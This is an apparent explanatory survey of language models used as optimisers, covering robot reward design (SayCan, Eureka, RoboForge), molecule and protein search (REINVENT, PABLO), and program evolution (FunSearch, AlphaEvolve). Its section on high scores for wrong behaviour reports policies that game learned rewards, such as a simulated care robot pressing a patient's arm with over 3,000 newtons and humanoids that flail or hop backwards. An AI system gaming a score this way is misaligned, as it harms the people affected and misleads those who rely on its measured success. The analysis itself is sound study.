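"No harm" refers only to this long-run rate. An adversarial or useless model could still waste about 19 of the first 100 trials under the example schedule, which matters a great deal if each trial takes a day. The second rule offers more protection early on, but only once the Gaussian process has enough results to identify bad proposals. A strict tolerance at the start would also reject the well-informed first guesses that are the main reason to use a language model.

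## Writing robot rewards for an external optimiser

In the tuning problems above, someone had already decided what to measure. For a robot that has to open a drawer, someone must write a score before an optimiser can search for the right movements, and a language model can write it.

General-purpose language models seldom produce motor commands directly. One reason, according to *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), is that these commands depend on the hardware and rarely appear in training text. Text about a robot standing up, for example, rarely gives the torque its hip motor needs. A robot also needs new commands many times a second at regular intervals, and *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) notes that language models are too slow and their timing too irregular for this. Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA do output actions,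 but they learned from robot recordings as well as text and images.

### SayCan multiplies two probabilities

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot 551 skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". Each skill has a policy, a trained program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Their system, SayCan, then works in a loop:

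1. The language model, Google's PaLM, reads the request and the steps so far. It gives each skill a probability of being the right next step.
2. A learned value function estimates each skill's chance of success in the current situation. Its training reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output can be read as a probability.
3. A program multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product.
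4. The skill's policy moves the robot, and the loop repeats until the chosen step is "done".

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view:

| Skill | Useful | Feasible now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Picking up a sponge ranks highest on the language model's score alone, even though the robot cannot see one, and going to the table ranks highest on the value function alone. When the two scores are multiplied, finding a sponge ranks highest. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80, which would raise the product for that action to 0.40.

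The language model supplies half of the score, and a program chooses the skill. The program compares every skill, so its choice is exact, but it looks only one step ahead.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly 84% of the time and completed 74% of the tasks. Without the value function, it planned correctly 67% of the time. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as whether part of the job was already done (64% against 18%). Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model, which often stopped long tasks too early, and 35% to the value function.

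SayCan also depends on the quality of its skills. After the researchers added skills for handling drawers, it planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because the movements failed.

### Language to Rewards lets a planner find the motion

Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed skills with a reward function, which scores the robot's state and actions at each moment. Theirs has the form

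R = −Σᵢ wᵢ n(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target, n turns the difference into a penalty, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that penalty counts. If the robot's body should be 0.5 metres high but is at 0.3, a weight of 2 gives a contribution of −0.4. The best possible total is 0.

The system turns a request into movement in four steps:

1. GPT-4 describes the desired motion in words by filling in a template written for that type of robot.
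2. A second GPT-4 prompt turns the description into code that sets the targets and weights of ready-made reward terms.
3. A planner searches in a simulator for a short sequence of actions with the highest total reward.
4. The robot carries out the action for the current moment, and the planner searches again from the new state.

Steps 3 and 4 are called model-predictive control. The planner is the optimiser, and the language model never chooses a joint movement. Because the planner works in real time, the user can watch the result and ask for changes. The researchers needed four instructions to make a four-legged robot stand up and moonwalk.

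The main comparison was between Language to Rewards and Code as Policies, in which the language model writes code that calls fixed skills. Both systems used GPT-4 and were tested on 17 simulated tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm and hand with 27 joints. Language to Rewards reliably solved 90% of the tasks, and Code as Policies solved 50%.

The fixed skills did well on tasks that closely matched one of them, such as touching an object. But the researchers supplied only three for the arm and hand: moving the palm, opening the hand and closing it. A larger library would probably have narrowed the gap, but someone would have had to build it.

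Leaving out the written description made the rewards worse. When the task was to open a drawer, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand towards the handle. The objective was right, but it gave the planner no guidance until the drawer began to move. Adding a term for reaching the handle solves this problem, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each helper term is something else a policy can exploit.

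### Eureka writes the whole reward

Language to Rewards can only combine terms that an engineer has supplied. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the entire reward function in Python:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each one that runs.
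4. A separate task score, such as the success rate, shows which policy is best.
5. A program records how the task score and each part of the best reward changed during training.
6. GPT-4 reads these statistics and writes 16 revised rewards.

Eureka repeats its search five times per task, with five rounds in each search, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task. It delegates the search for a policy, which controls the robot's movements, to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 still optimises the reward directly by proposing every new version, much as a language model proposes solutions in OPRO.

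The training statistics help because a poor task score alone doesn't show which part of the reward is at fault. If the value of one part never changes during training, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace that part. On nine of the tasks, the average score was 28.6% lower when GPT-4 received only the task score.

One reward that Ma and colleagues print is for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation:

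total = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty

The first two parts grow as the object nears its target and the fingertips near the object. The spin penalty applies above a speed of 0.5 and equals exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). It falls from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at 1.5, so it discourages slightly fast spinning but almost ignores very fast spinning, the opposite of what its name suggests. The code still runs, so the loop would correct the flaw only if it lowered the task score or GPT-4 identified it.

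Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report in the abstract that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract appears to include ties.

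The comparison is biased in both directions. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which favours the experts. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards and choose between them using the same task score that decided the comparison. The result is good evidence that automated search can replace much of the trial and error in reward design, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 understands rewards better than an expert who has the same number of attempts.

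### Simpler loops and reference motions

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six of these methods with equal training budgets. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best overall, but the other methods were hard to rank.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped: keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked, summarising the feedback, ranking rewards by task success, and showing the language model its last four turns. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers suggest this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

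Eureka also needs a task score, which many real tasks lack. In *RDA* (2026), a model that interprets images examines the robot's movements and diagnoses what went wrong. The Anthropic and Edinburgh researchers made five simple changes to this method, one of which supplies readings of the robot's state to the visual judge. The new version, ERA-U, clearly beat RDA across 21 tasks. ERA-S, a variant that ranks rewards by the benchmark's own score, clearly beat REvolve.

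Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, changed what the language model writes. Their system, RoboForge, uses an agent based on GPT-6 Astra and gives the policy a motion to imitate:

1. The agent sets a path for the body and targets for the limbs. A numerical solver finds joint angles that come as close as possible to those targets within the joints' limits.
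2. The system checks the motion for collisions and excessive speeds.
3. The agent writes a reward for following the motion, and reinforcement learning trains a policy.
4. The agent examines the policy's movements and revises the motion, the reward or both. It gets at most three training runs per task.

The researchers tested RoboForge on 19 simulated tasks with four robots. They compared it with a method modelled on Eureka, which revises only the reward, and with a version that never revises the motion once training begins. All three used GPT-6 Astra. The table gives average ratings from a user study (n = 57):

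| Robot | Eureka-style | Fixed motion | RoboForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four legs) | 2.79 | 3.93 | 4.10 |
| MicroDuck | 2.01 | 3.30 | 4.03 |
| Ostrich | 2.00 | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Gorilla | 1.59 | 3.14 | 3.77 |
| Overall | 2.10 | 3.60 | 3.97 |

Most of the improvement came from having a motion to imitate, which added 1.50 points, while revision added another 0.37. Revision helped most on the MicroDuck and the gorilla. In the gorilla's handstand, for example, the policy trained on a fixed motion let the legs rotate outwards, and the robot lost its balance. RoboForge changed the motion so that the robot folded its legs inwards before turning upside down. The researchers also built the gorilla and ran learned behaviours on it.

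### Rewriting the controller itself

Kumar's Act-Observe-Rewrite does without a designed reward or a training stage. The coding agent Claude Code writes the controller, a Python program that finds objects in the camera image and calculates the arm's movements:

1. The controller makes one attempt at the task in a simulator.
2. The system saves images and a log of how far the attempt got.
3. The agent studies these alongside the controller's code, identifies the main cause of failure and rewrites the program.
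4. If the new program does not load properly, the system goes back to the previous one.

The language model chooses every new controller, so it is the optimiser. It works between attempts, while the Python program handles the rapid control.

The agent learned to lift a cube after only three calls to the language model and to put a can in a bin after two. The first program for the can task looked for a silver object, but the can appeared red in the camera image. The next one also detected a red marker on the bin, so the agent changed the program to follow only the largest red area.

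Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions. The early ones never succeeded because their position estimates were off by 5–8 centimetres. The agent eventually found a wrong sign in the formula that converts image positions into positions in space. Further corrections raised the success rate to 70% and then to 91%. SayCan could not have fixed this, because its language model can choose a skill but cannot change the skill's code.

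The remaining failures show the limits of this search, because the agent correctly identified that the gripper was knocking the lower cube but never found a way to avoid it. Eureka can try 16 rewards per round, whereas Kumar's agent tests one controller at a time. But the agent needs only one attempt at the task for each revision, while Eureka needs a full training run for each new reward.

All of Kumar's results come from simulation, and some rest on few trials. The finished lifting program succeeded in all four repeats, but a program with 80% reliability would do so 41% of the time. The can program's 20 out of 20 is stronger evidence. The choice of agent also mattered, since OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 solved none of the three tasks within the same number of attempts. *CaP-X* (2026) provides some evidence from real hardware, where a small language model trained to write control code from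 ready-made tools lifted a cube in 84% of trials and stacked one in 76%.

### Separating structure from numbers

Kumar's agent chooses both the structure of the controller and the numbers in it. *GenControl* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides these jobs between two levels. At the upper level, a language model proposes the structure, for example by adding a term that corrects a persistent error. At the lower level, particle swarm optimisation chooses the numbers. This method tests a group of settings together, then moves each one partly towards its own best result and partly towards the group's best. A simulator scores the tuned controller, and the language model uses the result to revise the structure.

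A proposed structure therefore gets a fair test. If the language model chose both the structure and the numbers, it might discard a good structure because the first numbers it tried were poor.

The test case was an electronic converter that raises 50 volts to 100. The output had to settle within 2 volts of the target and overshoot it by no more than 5%. The system began with a standard sliding-mode controller, whose abrupt switching between commands made the control signal chatter. The language model added a zone of gentler switching near the target and a rule that adapts to changing conditions. The final controller met both requirements.

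This is thin evidence for the two-level design. The starting controller was untuned, so the swarm might have improved it a great deal without structural changes. The abstract mentions hardware experiments, but the case study reports only simulations, and its progress graph is a "conceptual illustration" rather than a measured result.

Reward design can also be divided between a language model and an optimiser. In URDP, a language model revises the structure of the reward and Bayesian optimisation tunes its numerical parameters. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes URDP as far more sample-efficient than Eureka. If later rounds in Eureka-style methods mostly adjust weights, a numerical optimiser is a natural choice for that task.

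### High scores for the wrong behaviour

An optimiser maximises the reward as written, so a mistake in the reward is another silent formulation failure. Training can make the mistake harder to spot, because the score keeps rising as the policy gets better at the wrong thing.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a serious failure by a simulated care robot that had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A policy trained on rewards from a language model earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. But at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

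As a simplified example, suppose the robot earns one point for each time step in which it touches the right spot. A gentle policy presses with 5 newtons but slips off a fifth of the time, so it earns 80 points in 100 time steps. A policy that presses with 3,000 newtons never slips and earns 100. The optimiser selects the second policy because the reward does not account for force.

A penalty of 0.01 points per newton would fix the ranking. The gentle policy would earn 76 points and the forceful one would lose 2,900. But a penalty of 0.3 would subtract 1.5 points from the gentle policy's score for every moment of contact, more than the single point it earns. The best policy would then be never to touch the patient. The reward therefore has to include force and weight it correctly.

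The problem in the care-robot case was partly due to the benchmark, whose reference reward also gave the harmful policy a high score. The policy scored poorly on a second measure, based on human preferences, in the same benchmark.

The researchers found similar failures in simulated humanoids. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters, two of the researchers, judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. Two raters is a small sample, but the hand-written policies show that the score was faulty.

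One remedy is to replace the training statistics with a person's written comments, as Ma and colleagues did when they taught a humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred the new policy, which had a safer and steadier gait but was slightly slower. This works when a person can see what is wrong, but people cannot see contact force in a video. On the care tasks, human judgements of whether the robot had succeeded correlated only weakly with the benchmark (0.36, compared with 0.78 on simpler manipulation tasks).

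Giving the judge measurements as well as images should help it assess quantities that images don't show. ERA-U does this, but no method in the study, including ERA-U, consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks. RoboForge's reference motions address unnatural movement more directly, because a policy that hops backwards no longer earns a high reward for walking. Reference motions alone would not prevent excessive force, since two policies can follow nearly the same path while applying very different amounts of force.

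A limit on contact force would be more dependable than a reward term. Kumar's system restricts every movement command to a fixed range, whatever the controller outputs. A similar cap on force would hold even if the language model left force out of the reward or weighted it wrongly, although someone would still have to know that force needed a limit.

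## Designing molecules and proteins

A simulator can test a robot's movements in seconds, but to find out whether a new drug works, chemists have to make the molecule and measure what it does, which can take weeks. The molecule also needs several properties at once. For example, one that binds tightly to its target is useless as a pill if it doesn't dissolve.

One common way to combine property scores is to take their geometric mean. Suppose a molecule scores 0.9 for binding and 0.1 for solubility. The ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A molecule that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.5 either way, so it ranks higher under the geometric mean. This makes it harder for an optimiser to offset a terrible property with an excellent one.

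The result must also be a possible molecule. Programs often write molecules in SMILES, a text notation in which ethanol is CCO and benzene is c1ccccc1. The two 1s mark the atoms that join to close benzene's ring, so a string missing the last 1 doesn't describe a molecule. Other strings follow the notation but give a carbon atom five bonds, one more than it can form. A protein is a sequence of amino acids, usually written with 20 letters, and most random sequences don't fold into a stable shape.

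### REINVENT and Graph GA

REINVENT, introduced in 2017, is a neural network that writes SMILES strings. It is itself a small language model, but its training text consists of molecules instead of prose. It searches as follows:

1. The network learns from a large collection of known molecules to write new ones that resemble them. A frozen copy, called the prior, preserves this knowledge.
2. A second copy, the agent, writes a batch of molecules.
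3. A scoring program gives each one a score S, here between 0 and 1.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring molecules more likely in the next batch.

The last step sets a target for the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives each molecule:

log P_target = log P_prior + σS

Here σ sets how much the score counts. With σ = 20, a molecule with a prior value of −30 and a score of 0.8 has a target of −14, so training makes it much more likely. If its score were 0.1, its target would be only −28. The prior keeps the search close to familiar chemistry, because a bizarre string with a prior value of −80 has a target of −60 even if its score is perfect.

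Graph GA is a genetic algorithm that treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as links. It cuts two high-scoring molecules and joins a piece of one to a piece of the other. It also makes random changes such as replacing an atom or adding a bond, and discards results that break the rules of bonding. It uses no language model and no written knowledge of drugs.

### A language model that writes the objective

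Two agents from 2023, ChemCrow and Coscientist, connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools. Brunzema and colleagues class them with agents that have broad control of a scientific workflow but no explicit statistical model of the objective. Later agents include molecular generators among their tools. In *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* (2025), AgentD finds a known drug, such as the leukaemia treatment venetoclax, and writes its structure into a configuration file. It then runs REINVENT, which generates a wide range of molecules from scratch, and Mol2Mol, which generates close variations on the known drug. These molecules form a starting library for later property prediction and refinement.

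*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) gives the language model more control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes and revises the objectives, calls the tools and selects candidates, while REINVENT generates the molecules. In a second setup, the language model proposes molecules directly. The study covers four projects each from the drug companies GSK and Sanofi. The targets include factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting, and renin, which helps regulate blood pressure. For each project, the researchers held back compounds with published results. They then used a rank-based statistical test to compare the held-back compounds, the language model's proposals and REINVENT's proposals, two groups at a time.

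This test is more realistic than one with a known formula, because real projects do not come with a finished objective. REINVENT generates the molecules and Sonnet selects which of them to return, so both do part of the optimisation. If Sonnet left solubility out of the objective, REINVENT would search just as efficiently but could produce molecules that do not dissolve. Sonnet could still reject them at the end, but only if it detected the problem and the batch contained something better.

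dZiner, a 2024 agent described in *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), works without a separate generator. Its language model modifies a compound, reviews the earlier changes and looks up design rules in scientific papers.

### PABLO proposes every molecule

Maus, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design*, also leave the whole search to language models. Their system, PABLO, divides the work between three kinds of agent:

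1. The Explorer sees 20 earlier molecules with their scores, eight of them the best so far and the rest spread across the range. It proposes 10–20 new ones.
2. The Planner writes 8–10 strategies in words, such as replacing an unstable part of a molecule. A register records how often each strategy has produced an improvement.
3. Workers apply each strategy to two good but dissimilar molecules and keep any improvement. A Worker stops after three failures in a row.

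The Explorer and Planner use Intern-S1, an open model trained on scientific text, and the Workers use OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Before each test, a program removes invalid SMILES strings and repeated molecules, neither of which counts against the budget.

The main experiment used ten tasks from GuacaMol, a 2019 benchmark that scores molecules from 0 to 1 with published formulas. The table gives the average best score over five runs of 10,000 tests each. The figures for Graph GA and REINVENT come from an earlier benchmarking study.

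| Task | Graph GA | REINVENT | PABLO | PABLO with literature search | PABLO with task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median molecules 1 | 0.350 | 0.399 | 0.402 | 0.421 | 0.446 |
| Median molecules 2 | 0.324 | 0.332 | 0.343 | 0.364 | 0.416 |
| Perindopril | 0.625 | 0.644 | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.829 |
| Osimertinib | 0.880 | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Amlodipine | 0.783 | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.853 | 0.906 |
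| Sitagliptin | 0.689 | 0.080 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Zaleplon | 0.421 | 0.478 | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.716 |
| Valsartan | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.989 |
| Ranolazine | 0.810 | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.957 |
| Fexofenadine | 0.845 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| Sum | 5.727 | 5.549 | 7.347 | 7.546 | 8.063 |

PABLO's total is far higher than REINVENT's, but two tasks, valsartan and sitagliptin, account for 82% of the difference. On the other eight tasks, PABLO averages 0.70 and REINVENT 0.66.

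On the valsartan task, most molecules score exactly zero, and those scores give an optimiser no information about where to search next. Graph GA scored zero in every run. Maus and colleagues ensured that PABLO's starting set contained at least one molecule with a score above zero, so part of PABLO's lead on this task may come from a better start. Running Graph GA from the same starting molecules would show how much of the lead does.

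Maus and colleagues write that PABLO ranks first on every task against these earlier methods. But the amlodipine score in their main table, 0.853, matches the score of the version with literature search. Without that tool, PABLO scores 0.742, below Graph GA. In the same table, REINVENT is ahead of PABLO on the first task by 0.001, which is effectively a tie.

### Knowing the drug in advance

In its basic version, PABLO receives only SMILES strings and scores, without the name of the task. But a model trained on chemistry can still interpret the strings. If the best molecules so far all resemble osimertinib, a lung-cancer drug, the model may recognise the drug and use that to propose molecules more like it, which Graph GA can't do.

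Maus and colleagues argue that simple memorisation does not explain the results, because the scores improve gradually over thousands of tests instead of jumping to the optimum. This is good evidence, but the models could still be recognising the target drug and working towards it step by step.

The advantage is much clearer when the model is given a task description. In the amlodipine task, for example, the goal is a molecule that resembles this blood-pressure drug but has exactly three rings. A model that has learned amlodipine's structure can start there and adjust the rings. Maus and colleagues report that descriptions make many of the tasks nearly trivial, often giving near-optimal results within a few hundred tests, so they leave descriptions out of their main comparison. Descriptions also gave the agent in AgenticBBO-Bench much of its lead on molecule tasks.

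In a real project, nobody knows the target molecule in advance. Knowledge of similar drugs and of which changes usually improve solubility would still help, but GuacaMol can't distinguish the effect of this knowledge from the effect of knowing the target itself.

### Ten thousand tests or a hundred hours

A budget of 10,000 tests is realistic only if a program does the testing, since no ordinary project could make that many molecules one after another. Each test then takes little time, so the optimiser's own speed matters.

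A full PABLO run of 20,000 tests took about 100 hours, or 18 seconds per test. Maus and colleagues estimate the language-model cost at US$8 per run, compared with US$157 for LLAMBO, which took about as long. AlphaEvolve, in which a language model occasionally edits a program that generates the molecules, took about one hour and cost about US$0.19. It scored lower for the same number of tests, but a user could run it many times in the 100 hours that one PABLO run takes. Maus and colleagues accept that faster methods may be better when each test takes very little time or money.

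With slow simulations or laboratory experiments, 18 seconds per test would hardly matter. PABLO often reached strong scores within its first 1,000–5,000 tests, but most laboratories can't run nearly that many.

### Sequences with forbidden neighbours

When a test uses published drugs, it is hard to tell how much of a model's success comes from knowledge and how much from search. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2024; a different team from AgenticBBO-Bench's) avoids this problem by using artificial functions. An Ehrlich function scores a sequence of letters by two rules. First, certain letters cannot be adjacent, much as some changes stop a protein from folding. Second, the sequence must contain certain patterns, called motifs, with the right gaps between their letters.

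In a small example, each sequence has eight letters from A to D. One motif is an A with a D three places later, and the other is a B with a C three places later. AAADBBBC contains both and scores 1. AAADBBBB contains the whole first motif and half of the second, so it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If D may not follow B, then AAADBBBD is invalid and its score is minus infinity. Multiplying the motif scores makes the search harder, because completing one motif raises the score only slightly while another is mostly missing.

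A program generates each function at random, so no model can have memorised the answer. Chen and colleagues compared three methods on four functions. The specialist was LaMBO-2, a small network designed for protein sequences, with 314,000 parameters. The generalist was LLOME, which trains a language model with 2.8 billion parameters during the search. The third was a genetic algorithm, which also supplied the first 10,000 tested sequences to the other two. LLOME then repeats these steps for up to ten rounds:

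1. A program pairs each tested sequence with similar ones that scored higher.
2. Training teaches the language model to turn the worse sequence into the better one.
3. The model rewrites the best sequences several times without testing them.
4. It ranks the results by how probable it considers them, and the top 2,000 go to the test.

In the most successful version of LLOME, the reward during training equals the improvement in score. Raising a score from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.25, raising it from 0.25 to 1 gives 0.75, and lowering it gives nothing. The model's weights are updated after each round of results, unlike those of the models that Redko and colleagues tested.

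LLOME did better than the other methods on a function with an alphabet of 32 letters, sequences 32 letters long and four motifs. LaMBO-2 did best on a similar function with sequences 128 letters long. The methods did about equally well on the easiest functions, where they all found the optimum quickly, and on the hardest, where they all made almost no progress. Chen and colleagues had tuned the settings on the function where LLOME did best, so its lead may not carry over to other functions.

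The main strength of the specialist, LaMBO-2, was validity. It produced the most valid and the most varied sequences, and it lets a user set how many letters to change. When LLOME changed more than 30% of a sequence, the result was valid less than 20% of the time. LLOME had learned mostly from small edits, so it could refine a good sequence more reliably than it could produce a very different one.

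When ranking its own candidates, LLOME usually picked good sequences but often missed the best. Among the sequences it rated most probable, higher confidence was associated with smaller improvements. Brunzema and colleagues cite similar evidence that language models give poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates when used in Bayesian optimisation of molecules.

Prompting alone did worse. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking received the complete rules of the 32-letter function and wrote eight answers each. One of Gemini's was optimal, but most of the 16 were invalid or scored close to zero. Today's models would probably do better, especially if they could write code. Chen and colleagues prove that a solution exists by laying the motifs end to end and filling the gaps with repeated letters, and a short program could build a solution the same way. A model that knows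 the rules should therefore write that program instead of guessing sequences.

Ehrlich functions are also a simplification. To check their relevance, Chen and colleagues ran 64 versions of the genetic algorithm on small Ehrlich functions and on three sets of real biological measurements. The rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.89. But the check compared only genetic algorithms, so it does not show that a language model's lead over a specialist would carry over to real proteins.

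### High predictions for poor molecules

Outside such artificial tests, most searches optimise a prediction of the property instead of the property itself. Chen and colleagues warn that blindly optimising a learned predictor often finds many false optima, which are easy to find but useless in practice.

This can happen even if the predictor is right on average. Suppose weak molecules all have a true strength of 5, and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 7.5 among 100 of these molecules and about 8.9 among 10,000. In both cases, a molecule with a true strength of 7 and an accurate prediction would rank below a weak one. A larger search makes the problem worse because it finds larger errors.

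REINVENT, a genetic algorithm or a language model can all exploit a predictor's errors, because each searches for molecules with high predicted scores. This is a silent formulation failure, as with a faulty robot reward. A language model with good chemical knowledge might reject an absurd molecule that a genetic algorithm would keep, but it might also learn that the absurd feature raises the score and repeat it.

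Staying near known molecules reduces the risk of prediction errors, because predictors are usually most reliable close to their training data. REINVENT's prior indirectly keeps candidates near known molecules. Maus and colleagues also tried a strict limit in a separate task, designing short proteins that kill bacteria. Before testing, a program rejected every candidate that was not at least 75% similar to one of ten trusted sequences. PABLO still beat the other methods on the predicted score.

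Another precaution is to choose a varied batch, so that one error is less likely to spoil every candidate. Maus and colleagues had PABLO design 20 antibacterial proteins that differed strongly from one another, then made and tested them in the laboratory. The predictor had rated all 20 as active against a panel of 11 bacteria. Several had weak or undetectable activity, but for each of the 11 species, at least one of the 20 worked well.

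The experiment confirms that the search can find working proteins and that its predictor makes serious errors. It is weaker evidence for using a language model to run the search, because all 20 designs came from a single PABLO run. The comparison with other methods used only predicted activity, which can be higher because the protein is better or because the predictor's error is larger.

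## Searching for algorithms with an evolutionary loop

Graph GA evolves molecules by cutting and joining them under fixed chemical rules. Evolving computer programs is harder because a random change to working code usually breaks it, and researchers had to design suitable changes for each new kind of problem. A language model can make more sensible changes because it has learned from a large amount of human code. Instead of the model controlling the optimiser, a fixed evolutionary program can therefore run the search and call the model whenever it needs a new variant. Another program, the evaluator, runs and scores each variant.

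### One generation of FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system of this kind. One of the tests was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin where it would leave the least space.

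The researchers wrote the evaluator and a skeleton, a program that finds the bins with enough room for an item and picks the one with the highest priority. The language model writes only the function that sets the priority. The search begins with best fit, which looks like this in a simplified version that rates one bin at a time:

```python
def priority_v0(item, free_space):
    return -(free_space - item)
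```

One generation then goes as follows:

1. The evolutionary program picks one of several islands, which are populations that evolve separately.
2. It picks two functions from that island, favouring high scores and short code.
3. It puts both into a prompt in order of score, as priority_v0 and priority_v1, and adds the first line of an empty function called priority_v2.
4. The language model completes the empty function.
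5. The evaluator packs a set of training problems with the new function. It discards the function if the code crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid result.
6. Otherwise the new function joins the island with its score.

Every four hours, the program clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best function on a surviving island.

To pick functions in step 2, the program first groups those with identical results on every training problem. It picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature. If two groups' scores differ by 1, the better one has a 73% chance of being picked at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. The temperature falls as an island fills up and then returns to its starting value, so the search alternates between trying many groups and concentrating on the best.

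The language model was Codey, a version of PaLM 2 trained on code, and its weights stayed fixed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one because each search used about a million samples.

### A rule that leaves useful gaps

Suppose each bin holds 10 units, two open bins have 5 and 9 units free, and an item of size 4 arrives. Best fit puts it in the first bin, which leaves 1 and 9. If two items of size 5 follow, one goes into the second bin and the other needs a new bin. A variant might prefer an exact fit and otherwise choose the open bin with the most room:

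```python
def priority_v2(item, free_space):
    gap = free_space - item
    return 100 if gap == 0 else gap
```

This rule puts the first item in the second bin, which leaves a space of 5 in each bin, so both later items fit exactly. But if an item of size 9 had come next, best fit would have done better. The best rule depends on the mix of items, so the choice of training problems partly determines which rule scores highest.

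Several of the rules that FunSearch found use the fullest bin with room for the item only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise, they put the item where it leaves a larger gap that a later item can fill. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the number needed when all the items are known in advance.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
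| OR1 (fewest items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (most items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

First fit uses the first bin with enough room. For the OR sets, the search had trained only on problems of OR1's size, yet its lead was largest on OR4. The Weibull problems draw item sizes from a distribution like those in many real scheduling problems. The gains are large, but they are over two very simple rules. Earlier researchers had evolved packing rules without a language model, and some of those also beat best fit.

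### Four successes in 140 runs

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. The objective is to find the largest cap set. The language model again writes a priority function, and the skeleton repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line.

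In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so someone who ran the search ten times would have about a 25% chance of success. Peran and colleagues treat this as part of a reproducibility crisis in tool-making. The low rate is a good reason to doubt the method's reliability on hard problems, but not to doubt the result, because anyone can check the 512 points with a short program.

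Other problems were easier. Every run on bin packing beat the simple rules, and 60% of runs found a complete version of one building block for larger cap sets. The researchers read the program for that building block and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, which would have been harder to see in a list of points. They then searched only for symmetric solutions. This made the search space much smaller and led to a better result.

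### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve is the successor to FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the main differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Language models | Small | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
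| Prompt | Earlier solutions | Also background, test results and other feedback |
| Time per evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators at once |
| Objectives | One | Several |

Flash, the faster model, supplies most of the variants, while Pro supplies fewer but better ones. Both usually return edits instead of complete programs, quoting a passage of code and giving its replacement. The evaluator can start with easy tests and run the ones that need more computation only on variants that pass.

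For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a search program instead of a program that constructs the answer directly. Each search program receives the best answer so far and has a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs may be good at large improvements and later ones at small corrections.

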